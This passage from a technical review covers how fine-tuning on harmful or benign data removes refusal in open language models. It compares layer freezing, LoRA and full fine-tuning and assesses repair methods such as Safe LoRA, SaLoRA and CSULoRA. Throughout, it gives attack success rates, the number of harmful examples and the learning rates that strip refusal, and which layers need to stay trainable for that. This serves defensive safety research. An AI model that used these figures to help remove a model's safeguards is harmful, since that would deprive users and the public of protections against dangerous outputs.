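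| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.87–0.96 | 0.70–0.86 | 0.92–0.97 | 63 |

Across the six models, safe answers without a refusal phrase rose from 7% to 30% of the total. They were fluent, and two thirds of them contained a legal or ethical warning. For example, when asked for a program to steal company data, the frozen Llama model gave nothing an attacker could use. It only repeated the request and added that it was "highly illegal and unethical".

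Freezing therefore preserved some safety in several models, and the near-zero refusal rates overstate how badly it failed. In OLMo 2 13B, more than half of the answers were harmless. But Llama-3.1-8B, where the evidence that the damage moved to other layers is clearest, benefited least. Even the best of the six models gave unsafe answers far more often than the intact models, which almost never did.

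### How much harmful data freezing withstands

Freezing worked much better with fewer harmful examples. For each model, the researchers looked for a small number of examples at which the unrestricted attack still succeeded. They found no such number for OLMo 2 13B, because neither five nor ten examples removed its refusals. The table gives refusal rates for the other five models.

| Model | Harmful examples | Nothing frozen | Up to transition frozen | Other end frozen |
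|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.00–0.05 | 0.91–0.96 | 0.16–0.24 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 25 | 0.10–0.18 | 0.95–0.98 | 0.30–0.50 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 25 | 0.01–0.05 | 0.21–0.52 | 0.01–0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.33–0.60 | 0.26–0.35 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 0.05–0.13 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.80–0.87 |

For Llama, OLMo 2 7B and Tulu, the position of the frozen layers clearly mattered, since freezing the same number at the other end of the model protected refusal much less. For Yi, freezing either end worked about equally well, so the protection may come simply from training fewer layers. On Llama, the protection held at ten fine-tuning examples but had collapsed by 25.

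*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) reports a separate experiment that fits this pattern. Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on ten examples that give the model an obedient persona, the same kind of data that Qi and colleagues used to remove refusal in 2023. The jailbreak rate was 99.80% with nothing frozen, 79.61% with the bottom three layers frozen and 1.15% with the bottom six frozen. However, Llama-3.1-8B also withstood ten examples, and the result is little evidence of how well freezing would work with a hundred.

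A company offering fine-tuning would receive mixed datasets more often than purely harmful ones. Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 100 examples, some harmful and the rest from an ordinary task. These are the refusal rates.

| Harmful share | Nothing frozen | Layers 0–17 frozen | Other end frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.00–0.10 | 0.74–0.92 | 0.02–0.06 |
| 15% | 0.00–0.02 | 0.08–0.14 | 0.00–0.02 |
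| 35% | 0.00–0.02 | 0.00–0.04 | 0.00–0.02 |

The model still learned its task with the layers frozen. When 5% of the data was harmful, the loss on new task answers fell from 1.94 to between 1.52 and 1.56, compared with between 1.44 and 1.53 without freezing. Freezing slightly reduces learning. It protects a customer whose data accidentally contains a few harmful items, but it doesn't stop a customer who can add more.

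The number of harmful examples may matter more than their share. All these datasets had 100 examples, so 5% means five and 15% means fifteen. Together with the purely harmful runs, the results on Llama put the limit between 10 and 25 harmful examples, and probably below 15. In a dataset of 10,000, a 5% share would be 500 harmful examples, so freezing may not work there even though it worked at 5% in the small test.

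The transition depth also varies with the size of the attack. In the runs used to set the frozen region, the transition in Llama-3.1-8B was at layer 12 after five harmful examples and at layer 17 on average after 100. In all six models, it was deeper after 100 examples than after the smallest attack that worked. A developer who located refusal with a small test attack could therefore freeze too few layers.

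### The OLMo exceptions

A developer might respond by freezing nearly every layer. Lee and colleagues trained models on 100 harmful examples with only the last two layers, or only the last one, left trainable. Llama, Tulu, Qwen and Yi still lost refusal, refusing only 0% to 13% of requests. The OLMo models refused much more often. OLMo 2 7B refused 33% to 50% of requests with two trainable layers and 66% to 73% with one. OLMo 2 13B refused 71% to 78% with two and 90% to 96% with one, and Llama Guard rated none of its answers unsafe with one trainable layer.

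Position also mattered in the OLMo models, where leaving the same number of layers trainable at the bottom gave worse protection. It isn't known why these two models differ from the rest. One trainable layer out of 40 is also very little to offer a paying customer, and the tests of task learning were run on Llama with far fewer layers frozen.

In these runs, too, models that stopped refusing did not always give harmful answers. With every layer but the last frozen, Qwen refused at most 10% of requests, but Llama Guard rated no more than 3% of its answers unsafe. For Llama, it rated 45% to 62% unsafe. In some models, training only the end of the network may remove the wording of a refusal without making the model provide what was requested.

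Leaving only the bottom four layers trainable was more dangerous. All six models lost most of their refusals, and between 50% and 95% of answers were unsafe. This weakens the case for freezing only a middle band, which leaves these bottom layers trainable. Freezing from the bottom up prevents this attack but leaves the upper layers trainable, and training four of those was enough to remove most refusals in every model except OLMo 2 13B.

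### A parallel from editing facts

Research on factual knowledge had already shown that the place where a behavior can be restored is not necessarily the best place to change it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) studied 652 facts stored in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers.

They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The method adds random noise to the vectors for a sentence's subject, so that the model can no longer complete the sentence correctly, and then restores the original values in a few neighboring MLP layers. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that this restoration recovers. In one example, GPT-J gave "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the city of the Space Needle, and noise reduced this to 0.001. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.5, the effect would be 0.499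 / 0.922, or about 0.54.

The researchers then edited one layer at a time to make the model state something false, mainly with ROME, which makes a rank-one change to an MLP's down-projection matrix. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible increase. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, edits should work best at layers with a large tracing effect.

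Larger tracing effects did not predict more successful edits. At layer 6 of GPT-J, where ROME edits are usually made, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

These statistics need care because edit success varied little across most layers. Edits achieved 99% of the intended change on average at layer 6 and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last. That makes a strong correlation within a single layer hard to find, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects the poor results at the last layer. However, Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, models and measures. The most informative result is that an edit to almost any layer could overwrite a fact, regardless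 of where tracing had located it.

They also looked for a version of the task in which tracing would help. Tracing results predicted editing success to some extent when the edit, like tracing itself, had to recover the correct answer from a noised subject. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer from the tracing results.

Editing is a close but inexact parallel to freezing. In GPT-J, a deliberate edit worked at layers where tracing had found little. In Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary training reached a solution in upper layers that patching had not pointed to. Freezing is also a harder test than editing, because a defender has to block every route to the unwanted behavior, while an editor needs only one that works.

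A successful edit is weak evidence of location for the same reason. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) searched for the best edit to a model's internal representations at a given place. They found that edits at randomly chosen places could change behavior as effectively as aligning the whole model. So when freezing or editing a chosen region works, researchers need a control elsewhere in the network to show that the choice of region mattered.

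Localization can still help. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues, in response to Hase and colleagues, that some localization methods are better than others. In its experiments, fine-tuning the components that first retrieve a fact removed the fact more robustly than fine-tuning the components that turn it into an answer, because the information could no longer be recovered by asking for it in another format. The refusal runs with few harmful examples also suggest that localization can help, since freezing the layers up to the transition usually protected refusal more than freezing the same number of layers at the end of the model.

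The benefit may not carry over from one model to another. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) compared localized training with ordinary fine-tuning for correcting AI agents' mistakes in five model families. In Qwen, localized training changed 3.3 million parameters instead of 15 million, cut the need for human correction by 84% to 86% in three runs, and left general ability unchanged. It failed in Gemma, Nemo, OLMo 3 and Phi-4, in ways that ranged from a collapse in behavior to a loss of existing abilities.

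## Full fine-tuning and low-rank updates compared on one hundred harmless examples

When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat on Alpaca's harmless instructions in 2023, LoRA weakened refusal slightly more than full fine-tuning did. In a comparison on newer models, full fine-tuning weakened refusal much more than LoRA did.

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 100 to 5,000 Alpaca examples, using either full fine-tuning or LoRA at rank 32. They started from the released version of each model and from two versions they had trained further to refuse, one on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000. GPT-4o mini judged the models' answers to the 330 prohibited requests in HEx-PHI. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over two training runs.

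| Starting model | Before | Full, 100 | LoRA, 100 | Full, 5,000 | LoRA, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 71.2 | 44.8 |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 74.8 | 58.8 |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 67.6 | 31.2 |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3 | 63.6 | 4.5 | 57.9 | 9.1 |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0 | 72.4 | 0.1 | 69.4 | 21.2 |
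| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 67.5 | 2.5 | 57.6 | 16.7 |

After training on 100 harmless examples, the released Llama model complied with about 250 of the 330 requests with full fine-tuning and about 8 with LoRA. By 5,000 examples, LoRA's protective effect had largely disappeared in Llama but mostly remained in Qwen.

Extra safety training brought the attack success rate to zero but did little to make the safety last through fine-tuning. The Llama model with 256 extra safety examples was safer than the released model before fine-tuning but less safe afterward, with both full fine-tuning and low-rank updates. For a Llama model trained to refuse with a preference method, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 67.0% after fine-tuning on 100 examples and to 67.9% after 5,000.

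The loss appears milder on other tests. On StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, the released Llama model resisted 44.8% of requests. The version trained with 10,000 safety examples resisted 90.5% before full fine-tuning on 100 examples and 47.0% after. By that measure, fine-tuning removed little more than the gain from the extra safety training. On HEx-PHI, however, it left the same model far less safe than the released one.

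### Whether the two methods were matched

Guo and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00005 for full fine-tuning and 0.0002 for LoRA, which is four times as high. Thinking Machines had found that the best rate for LoRA is about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Nair and Tao (2026), in *The Fine-Tuning Trap*, used that tenfold ratio, with 0.00002 for full fine-tuning and 0.0002 for LoRA, reasoning that an adapter starts at zero and needs larger steps. By this rule of thumb, Guo and colleagues' rate for full fine-tuning was two and a half times the rate that would have matched their LoRA rate.

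Scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge exam, suggest that this was too high for Llama.

| Starting model | Before | Full, 100 | LoRA, 100 | Full, 5,000 | LoRA, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 68.6 | 55.0 | 68.2 | 28.0 | 65.3 |
| Qwen, as released | 74.3 | 69.7 | 74.2 | 50.6 | 71.7 |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 74.0 | 70.9 | 74.1 | 49.3 | 71.6 |

Guessing would score 25%, so Llama lost almost a third of its score above chance after 100 harmless examples and nearly all of it after 5,000. Guo and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as comparatively mild, which fits Qwen after 100 examples much better than Llama. A model that has lost this much ability has changed far more than its LoRA counterpart, and it would be surprising if refusal had survived.

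*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) calls for safety measurements to take capability into account. A crude way to do this here is to compare runs that lost about the same amount of knowledge. For the Qwen model with 256 safety examples, full fine-tuning on 100 examples lowered the MMLU score by 3.1 points, and LoRA on 5,000 lowered it by 2.4. The attack success rates were 72.4% and 21.2%, respectively, so a large gap remains.

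Results from a third method, ASAM, support the same conclusion. ASAM trains every weight but steers training toward solutions where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. With 100 examples, ASAM lowered the released Qwen model's MMLU score by only 1.0 point, less than LoRA did with 5,000, but the attack success rate was 32.7%, compared with 9.1% for LoRA.

Llama has no such pair, because even the mildest full fine-tuning run lost far more knowledge than the harshest LoRA run. This makes the experiment's most striking numbers, 75.4% and 2.4%, the hardest to interpret. The Qwen results are better evidence that LoRA itself protects refusal during benign fine-tuning. But the loss of exam knowledge is only a proxy for how much the model changed, and the reported scores don't measure how well each model learned to follow Alpaca's instructions.

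### Gentler full fine-tuning

In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the damage from benign fine-tuning to poor training settings. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly, another set of ordinary instructions, while varying the batch size, the learning rate and the number of examples used for each update. At lower learning rates, they trained for longer so that the model still learned the task. The next table gives results, in percent, for full fine-tuning with ordinary settings, full fine-tuning with tuned settings, and LoRA.

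| Measure | Full, ordinary | Full, tuned | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, AdvBench | 16.0 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Attack success, jailbreak prompts | 57.5 | 48.9 | 44.4 |
| Compliance with harmless prompts | 80.5 | 74.8 | 73.3 |

On AdvBench, tuning removed almost all of LoRA's advantage. The tuned model also scored slightly higher on a general helpfulness test (4.9 out of 10, up from 4.5), so it had not simply learned less. But both it and the LoRA model answered fewer of the harmless prompts, which are worded to resemble jailbreaks, so part of the gain in safety may come from refusing more often in general.

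The learning rate matters most for interpreting the newer experiment. Kim and colleagues found that at 0.00005, the rate Guo and colleagues used for full fine-tuning, the attack success rate rose early and stayed high however long training continued. The two studies used different Llama models, so the same rate may not be equally damaging in both. Repeating the 100-example comparison at 0.00002 or below would take little compute and would probably shrink the gap between full fine-tuning and low-rank updates.

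Better training settings reduced the attack success rate but did not always eliminate it. On AdvBench, the rate fell from 63.5% to 13.3% for a 3-billion-weight Qwen model and from 49.0% to 18.3% for Phi-3. The data also mattered. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 15,000 examples from ORCA, a dataset of worked explanations, left the attack success rate at zero.

Kim and colleagues also propose averaging the weights during training:

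averaged weights ← η × averaged weights + (1 − η) × current weights

With η at 0.25, this lowered the rate on Llama to 2.7%, which they attribute to including the original weights in the average. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the formula as written, because the original weights' share shrinks by a factor of four at each update and is below one in a million after ten. The method may well work, but probably for another reason.

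*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* also compares full fine-tuning with LoRA, on smaller models. It used the same learning rate for both methods, with one pass over the data for full fine-tuning and three for LoRA. A judge model scored answers to AdvBench requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, full | Llama-3.2-3B, LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
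| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| Alpaca, 100 at random | 2.68 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 1.76 |
| Math problems, 100 at random | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Alpaca, 100 chosen by gradient | 3.15 | 3.68 | 1.18 | 3.70 |
| 100 harmful examples | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

LoRA protected Llama from every harmless dataset but gave Qwen little or no protection. Guo and colleagues found the reverse pattern after 5,000 examples, so any protection from LoRA seems to depend on the model and the settings. With harmful examples, which train the model to comply, LoRA did more damage than full fine-tuning in both models.

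### Gradient conflict as a rival explanation

Researchers disagree about why fine-tuning on harmless data affects refusal. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) sorts the proposed explanations by whether they focus on the model, the data or how the weights move. The main explanation based on data is gradient conflict, in which some harmless examples push the weights in much the same direction as harmful ones would. If a few such examples cause the loss of refusal, removing them should preserve it.

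Guo and colleagues tested this with two published ways of ranking examples. The first measures the cosine similarity between the gradient of each Alpaca example and the gradient of a set of harmful examples. They fully fine-tuned Llama on the 100 examples whose gradients conflicted least with the harmful gradient, and on 100 random ones. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Starting model | Random | Least conflict, first ranking | Least conflict, second ranking |
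|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 76.2 | 52.7 | 66.7 |
| 256 safety examples | 83.0 | 54.2 | 61.8 |
| 10,000 safety examples | 63.4 | 54.6 | 70.6 |

Avoiding conflict usually reduced the share of attacks that succeeded, by up to 29 percentage points, but more than half still succeeded in every case. Guo and colleagues conclude that conflict affects how bad the damage is, but that damage can occur without it.

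That is right for their training settings but may not hold for milder ones, since a run harsh enough to erase a third of the model's exam knowledge could break refusal with almost any data. In the tests on Llama-3.2-3B above, full fine-tuning on 100 random Alpaca examples raised the harmfulness score only to 1.76, while 100 examples chosen for their similarity to harmful ones raised it to 3.70. The choice of examples accounted for most of the damage in those tests. A ranking made before training also reflects only the starting weights, because an example's gradient changes as the weights do.

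### Fisher information and the late layers

Guo and colleagues' own explanation is that refusal depends on a few sensitive directions in the weights near the output. They measure sensitivity with Fisher information, which describes how much a model's output probabilities change when its weights change slightly. For each example, the researcher computes the gradient g of the answer's log-probability, which has one number per weight. The Fisher matrix F is the average of g times its own transpose:

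F = average of g gᵀ

In a model with two weights, suppose two examples have gradients (3, 1) and (3, −1). Averaging the outer product of each gradient with itself gives a matrix F with rows (9, 0) and (0, 1). For a small change Δ in the weights, the KL divergence between the old and new outputs is approximately ½ΔᵀFΔ. Changing the first weight by 0.1 therefore gives a divergence of about ½ × 9 × 0.01, or 0.045, while the same change to the second weight gives about 0.005. The eigenvalues of F, 9 and 1, measure the sensitivity along its main directions. The largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness, and here it accounts for 90% of the sum of the eigenvalues.

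A full Fisher matrix for an 8-billion-weight model would be impossibly large, so Guo and colleagues estimated a separate one for each weight matrix. They used 100 harmful requests paired with refusals and, for comparison, 100 science questions paired with correct answers. They report three main findings for Llama:

- Before the extra safety training, the top direction held 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science answers.
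- Safety training lowered the sharpness for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers.
- Full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples then raised it 11.2-fold in the last layer's MLP down matrix. For science answers, the rise was 1.2-fold.

They interpret this as a change in routing, in which the model still represents a request as harmful but the late layers no longer turn that representation into a refusal.

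The rise in sharpness could be a symptom of lost refusal instead of its cause. The gradients are for a fixed refusal, so Lyu and colleagues' 1 − p rule applies. If a token's probability p falls from 0.99 to 0.90, the gradient on its score grows tenfold and its square, which goes into the Fisher matrix, grows a hundredfold. A model that refuses confidently will therefore look flat by this measure and will look sharp as it becomes less confident, even if nothing else about its geometry changes. The science answers should also change less, since accuracy on them fell only from 90.9% to 77.4%.

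This objection does not fully explain the results, because a general loss of confidence would not by itself make sharpness fall further in the middle layers while it rose in the last ones. But the flatness of the safety-trained model is also hard to reconcile with the theory. Low sharpness means that small changes to the weights should barely affect refusal, yet 25 updates destroyed most of it.

Guo and colleagues also attribute LoRA's protection to lower sharpness near the output. Their Fisher comparison covers only the fully fine-tuned model, so they infer this explanation from the attack success rates.

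### A patch at the last layer

Guo and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the late layers cause the loss of refusal. They took a safety-trained Llama model that had undergone benign fine-tuning and replaced its hidden state at the start of the answer with the one from before fine-tuning, one layer at a time. They measured how much each patch restored the refusal margin, which is the lead of the most likely refusal token over the most likely compliance token at that position. Patching deeper layers restored more of the margin, and patching the last layer restored 96.9% of it.

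That figure is very little help in locating the damage. After the last layer, only a normalization step and the output matrix remain before the model scores the next token. A hidden state copied at that point nearly determines the scores, so the patch would restore almost the whole margin whether fine-tuning had damaged layer 2, layer 15 or layer 31. Lee and colleagues therefore used the last-layer patch only as an upper bound. The reverse patch, which removed refusal from the safety-trained model, has the same weakness. Lee and colleagues also found that deleting the refusal direction at the final layer alone eliminated refusal in intact models, which had no damage.

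The growth of the effect with depth is more informative, and it seems to conflict with their result. In Llama-3.1-8B damaged by harmful examples, patching restored refusal from about layer 15 of 32. But they patched every token, whereas Guo and colleagues patched one. After a single-token patch at layer 15, attention in the later layers still draws on damaged hidden states from the rest of the prompt, which can undo the repair. Fewer such layers follow a later patch, so the effect would tend to grow with depth anyway.

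The attacks also differed. One used LoRA on the attention matrices with harmful data, and the other used full fine-tuning with harmless data, so they may well damage different layers. Patching every token in the model fine-tuned on harmless data would show whether they do.

Guo and colleagues have somewhat better evidence that the refusal signal survives. They used a technique called the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalization and output matrix to the hidden state at each layer, to see which tokens scored highest there. In the fine-tuned model, the scores of refusal tokens still rose through the middle and late layers, but those of compliance tokens rose earlier and ended higher. This supports the idea that fine-tuning outweighed refusal without erasing it, although the logit lens only observes the model and cannot show how later layers use the signal.

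### Restoring refusal with a few safety examples

Refusal was easy to restore, as expected if the mechanism behind it is mostly intact. After the 100-example run, further training on 10 safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% in both model families. After the 5,000-example run, 50 were enough. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuning* finds that the shape of the loss on harmful content stays much the same after fine-tuning, whichever method is used. This too suggests that safety behavior has shifted within the weights rather than disappeared.

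A company that fine-tunes models for customers could take advantage of the fast recovery by adding a short round of safety training at the end. The speed is weaker evidence about what the model retained from its original safety training. One control would be to give the same ten examples to a base model that had never learned to refuse. If that model learned to refuse just as quickly, we could not infer from speed that any earlier safety training had survived. Ten examples might also teach a model to refuse too much, and the mostly multiple-choice exams used to check for side effects might not detect this. In the Llama model with 10,000 safety examples, accuracy on one reading test fell from 66.5% to 55.8% during recovery from the 5,000-example run, and the corresponding Qwen model lost 13 points.

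Guo and colleagues also started the fine-tuned model's answers with a fixed refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry", without changing any weights. This cut the attack success rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in the Llama model with 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the one with 10,000. They argue that the phrase adds no knowledge about safety, so that knowledge must still be in the model. But Qi and colleagues found that an apologetic opening also made base models refuse, so the phrase can work even if no effect of safety training remains. Still, the much better result with 10,000 examples suggests that some of that training survived.

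### The fourth-power law

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* tries to explain mathematically why harmless training can do sudden damage. It assumes that refusal depends on a few sharp directions in the weights and that benign fine-tuning initially moves the weights in other directions. Its main result is that damage then grows with the fourth power of training time.

The first concerns how much harm a movement does. By the Fisher approximation, if the weights move a distance s along a direction with sensitivity λ, the damage is

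damage ≈ ½λs²

The second concerns how far the weights move. Suppose training follows the negative gradient −g continuously. After a short time t, the change in the weights is

change ≈ −t g + ½t² Hg

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. The first term is the initial velocity multiplied by time, and the second comes from acceleration, because the gradient itself changes as the weights move. If g has no component along the sensitive direction, the first term contributes nothing there. Writing a for the component of Hg along that direction leaves s ≈ ½at². Substituting this into the damage formula gives

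damage ≈ ½λ(½at²)² = λa²t⁴/8

Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 2⁴, or 16.

Training can begin to change a sensitive weight that it doesn't affect at first. For example, let x be a harmless weight and y a sensitive one, both starting at 0, and let the fine-tuning loss be −x − xy. At the start, changing y has no effect on the loss, so training increases only x. Once x is above zero, increasing y also lowers the loss. After a short training time t, x is about t and y is about ½t². With λ = 8, the damage is about t⁴, which is 0.0001 at t = 0.1 and 0.0016 at t = 0.2.

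In plain gradient descent, t is roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates. Raising the rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 for the same number of updates would multiply early damage by 2.5⁴, or about 39. That would help explain why Kim and colleagues found the learning rate so important. But the formula depends only on the product, so a lower rate should give no protection if training runs proportionally longer. Their gentler runs often lasted longer and still did less damage, which suggests that large steps do a kind of harm that the formula misses because it assumes a smooth path.

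The law rests on several assumptions:

- The model starts at an optimum for the safety behavior, though an appendix relaxes this.
- Sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, and the initial gradient nearly avoids them.
- The acceleration has a definite component along those directions.
- Training follows the gradient smoothly. Real runs take finite steps on small batches, usually with an optimizer that rescales each weight's update.

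If the initial gradient points along a sensitive direction, s grows in proportion to t and the damage in proportion to t², so doubling the time multiplies the damage by only 4. Even a slight initial component along that direction dominates at the very start, because t is larger than t² when t is small. The proof also leaves an error term of order t³ in the damage. At t = 0.1, t³ is ten times t⁴, so the proof as written does not establish the fourth-power law at very short times unless that term is negligible. The law can also describe only early damage. Under full fine-tuning, the released Llama model was no less safe after 5,000 examples than after 100.

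The paper's experiments test parts of the theory, but not the law itself. They confirm that sensitivity for safe answers is concentrated in a few directions within each weight matrix. The paper also computes an overlap score, ΔᵀFΔ, from the actual change in the weights and compares it with the harmfulness of the resulting model. In full fine-tuning, the score mostly separated harmful datasets from harmless ones, though not the Alpaca examples chosen by gradient. With LoRA, it showed no clear relationship to harmfulness. The paper suggests that LoRA's strong new directions make the original Fisher matrix a poor guide. Calculating the acceleration term would have taken too much computation, so the step that produces the fourth power remains untested.

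The paper calls the loss of safety inevitable when its conditions hold, but they evidently don't always hold strongly enough to cause measurable harm. Llama-3.2-3B's harmfulness score was 1.11 before the paper's own LoRA training on math problems and 1.10 after, and training on the ORCA data did no measurable harm to Llama-2-7B-Chat. A direct test would record the KL divergence on refusals after 1, 2, 4 and 8 small updates on harmless data. Each doubling of the number of updates should multiply the divergence by about 16 if the law is right, and by about 4 if the gradient points along sensitive directions from the start.

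## Projecting or trimming a low-rank update to restore refusal

Freezing layers requires control of the training run. A developer who receives a model after fine-tuning can instead try to repair it by editing the weight update. The developer can compute the update by subtracting the original weights from the new ones, or get it from the adapter file if there is one. If the damage to refusal comes from a few directions in the update, the developer can remove those directions and keep most of what the model learned. This doesn't require the training data.

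### Safe LoRA

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, choose which directions to keep by comparing two public versions of the same model, usually the base version and the chat version. For each weight matrix they compute

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. V is the change that alignment training made. Multiplying a fine-tuning update ΔW by C favors the part of its output that lies along the directions alignment training changed most. The method then applies a threshold τ:

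use CΔW if the cosine similarity of ΔW and CΔW is below τ; otherwise keep ΔW

Hsu and colleagues assume that updates far from V are the ones that damage safety, so they leave the others alone.

Suppose V has rows (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.1). Then C has rows (0.18, 0) and (0, 0.04), and an update that added (1, 1) to the output now adds (0.18, 0.04). The update shrinks a great deal in both directions, but less in the first, which alignment changed more. The method can therefore weaken an update as well as redirect it.

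The paper also gives an exact projection, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, which took about 250 times as long to compute as the fast version used for the main results. In the example, the exact projection would return every update unchanged, because V has full rank and its outputs cover every direction. However, it restored most of Llama 2's safety, so the real V presumably had less than full rank, or rounding errors affected the inverse.

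The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the models did not refuse, as measured by phrase matching. The adapters had rank 8 and were applied to the query and value matrices.

| Model and fine-tuning data | Before | LoRA | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, 100 harmful examples | 3.0 | 95.8 | 3.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 3.0 | 45.5 | 8.8 |
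| Llama 2 7B, Alpaca | 3.0 | 86.7 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, 100 harmful examples | 7.3 | 94.9 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, summaries and 100 harmful examples | 6.4 | 20.6 | 10.3 |

The mixed runs are more informative than the runs on purely harmful data, where throwing the adapter away would have worked just as well. On Llama 2, Hsu and colleagues projected about 11% of the adapted layers, and the summary score (word overlap with a reference summary) fell only from 50.7% to 49.8%. The original model scored 34%, so the projected model kept about 95% of the improvement from fine-tuning. Llama 3 needed projection in about 35% of layers.

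*A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) found a weaker effect in an outside test of Safe LoRA on Llama 2 7B after harmful fine-tuning on three tasks. The average harmfulness score fell from 40.5 to 17.6, and average task accuracy fell from 67.5% to 64.7%. On math word problems, the harmfulness score was still 36.0, down from 56.0.

### Changing which part of the update survives

Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, object that Safe LoRA depends heavily on its settings and can't be used when the base version of a model isn't public. Their method needs only the chat model and about 300 harmful prompts with safe answers. They feed these to the model, record the output of each weight matrix and use singular value decomposition to find its 32 strongest output directions, U. They then insert a fixed matrix after the adapter:

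C = I − UUᵀ

adapted output = (W′ + CBA)x

C deletes whatever the adapter would add along the directions in U. Because C stays in place throughout training, the adapter has to learn its task using the other directions. This made training harder, so Li, Si and colleagues start B and A from values suited to the task instead of starting B at zero. They also adjust the original matrix, giving W′, so that the model's behavior is unchanged at the start.

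They fine-tuned several models at rank 16 on Alpaca's harmless instructions, then tested the models on AdvBench requests that they had not used to build C. The table gives the percentage of answers that Llama Guard rated unsafe.

| Model | Before | LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 23.7 | 15.7 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 11.7 | 8.5 | 2.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 47.8 | 82.5 | 63.0 | 31.7 |

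SaLoRA did not hurt learning in a separate run on commonsense questions, where Llama 2 7B averaged 62.9% with SaLoRA and 59.2% with ordinary LoRA.

Safe LoRA and SaLoRA treat safety-related directions in nearly opposite ways. Safe LoRA moves an update toward the directions that alignment training changed, while SaLoRA keeps it out of the directions that are most active during a refusal. Both methods can work because they calculate these directions differently. But their success is hard to reconcile with the idea of a single safety region in the weights that every update should either stay inside or avoid. Ponkshe and colleagues, who found no such region, warn that filtering out safety-related directions will also suppress ordinary learning.

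Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, return to the difference V but replace the threshold with gradual shrinking. They find the main input directions of V as well as its main output directions, and split each update into four blocks: inside both sets, inside only the input set, inside only the output set, and outside both. The block inside both sets stays as it is. Each of the others is multiplied by

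γ = 1 / (1 + E_block / E_ref)

E_ref = E_both + 0.05 × E_total

where E is a block's energy, the sum of its squared entries. Suppose the block inside both sets has energy 2 and the others have 5, 2 and 1. The total is 10, so E_ref is 2.5, and the three multipliers are 0.33, 0.56 and 0.71. The largest block outside the aligned directions shrinks most, but nothing disappears completely.

The researchers tested this on 20,000 examples, of which 5% were harmful and the rest taught models to follow detailed instructions. The next table gives the attack success rate on AdvBench, measured by phrase matching, and accuracy at following instructions, both in percent.

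| Method | Llama 3.2 3B, attacks | Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy | Gemma 3 4B, attacks | Gemma 3 4B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.7 | 73.6 | 2.5 | 76.5 |
| LoRA | 60.6 | 83.0 | 48.9 | 84.4 |
| Safe LoRA | 62.1 | 80.9 | 4.0 | 85.1 |
| SaLoRA | 40.6 | 81.6 | 54.6 | 85.0 |
| CSULoRA | 1.7 | 79.2 | 1.4 | 85.8 |

CSULoRA restored refusal in both models. It kept all of the accuracy gain on Gemma but only about 60% of it on Llama. The results come from one training run per method, and Safe LoRA ran at its default threshold of 0.5, which may have been wrong for Llama.

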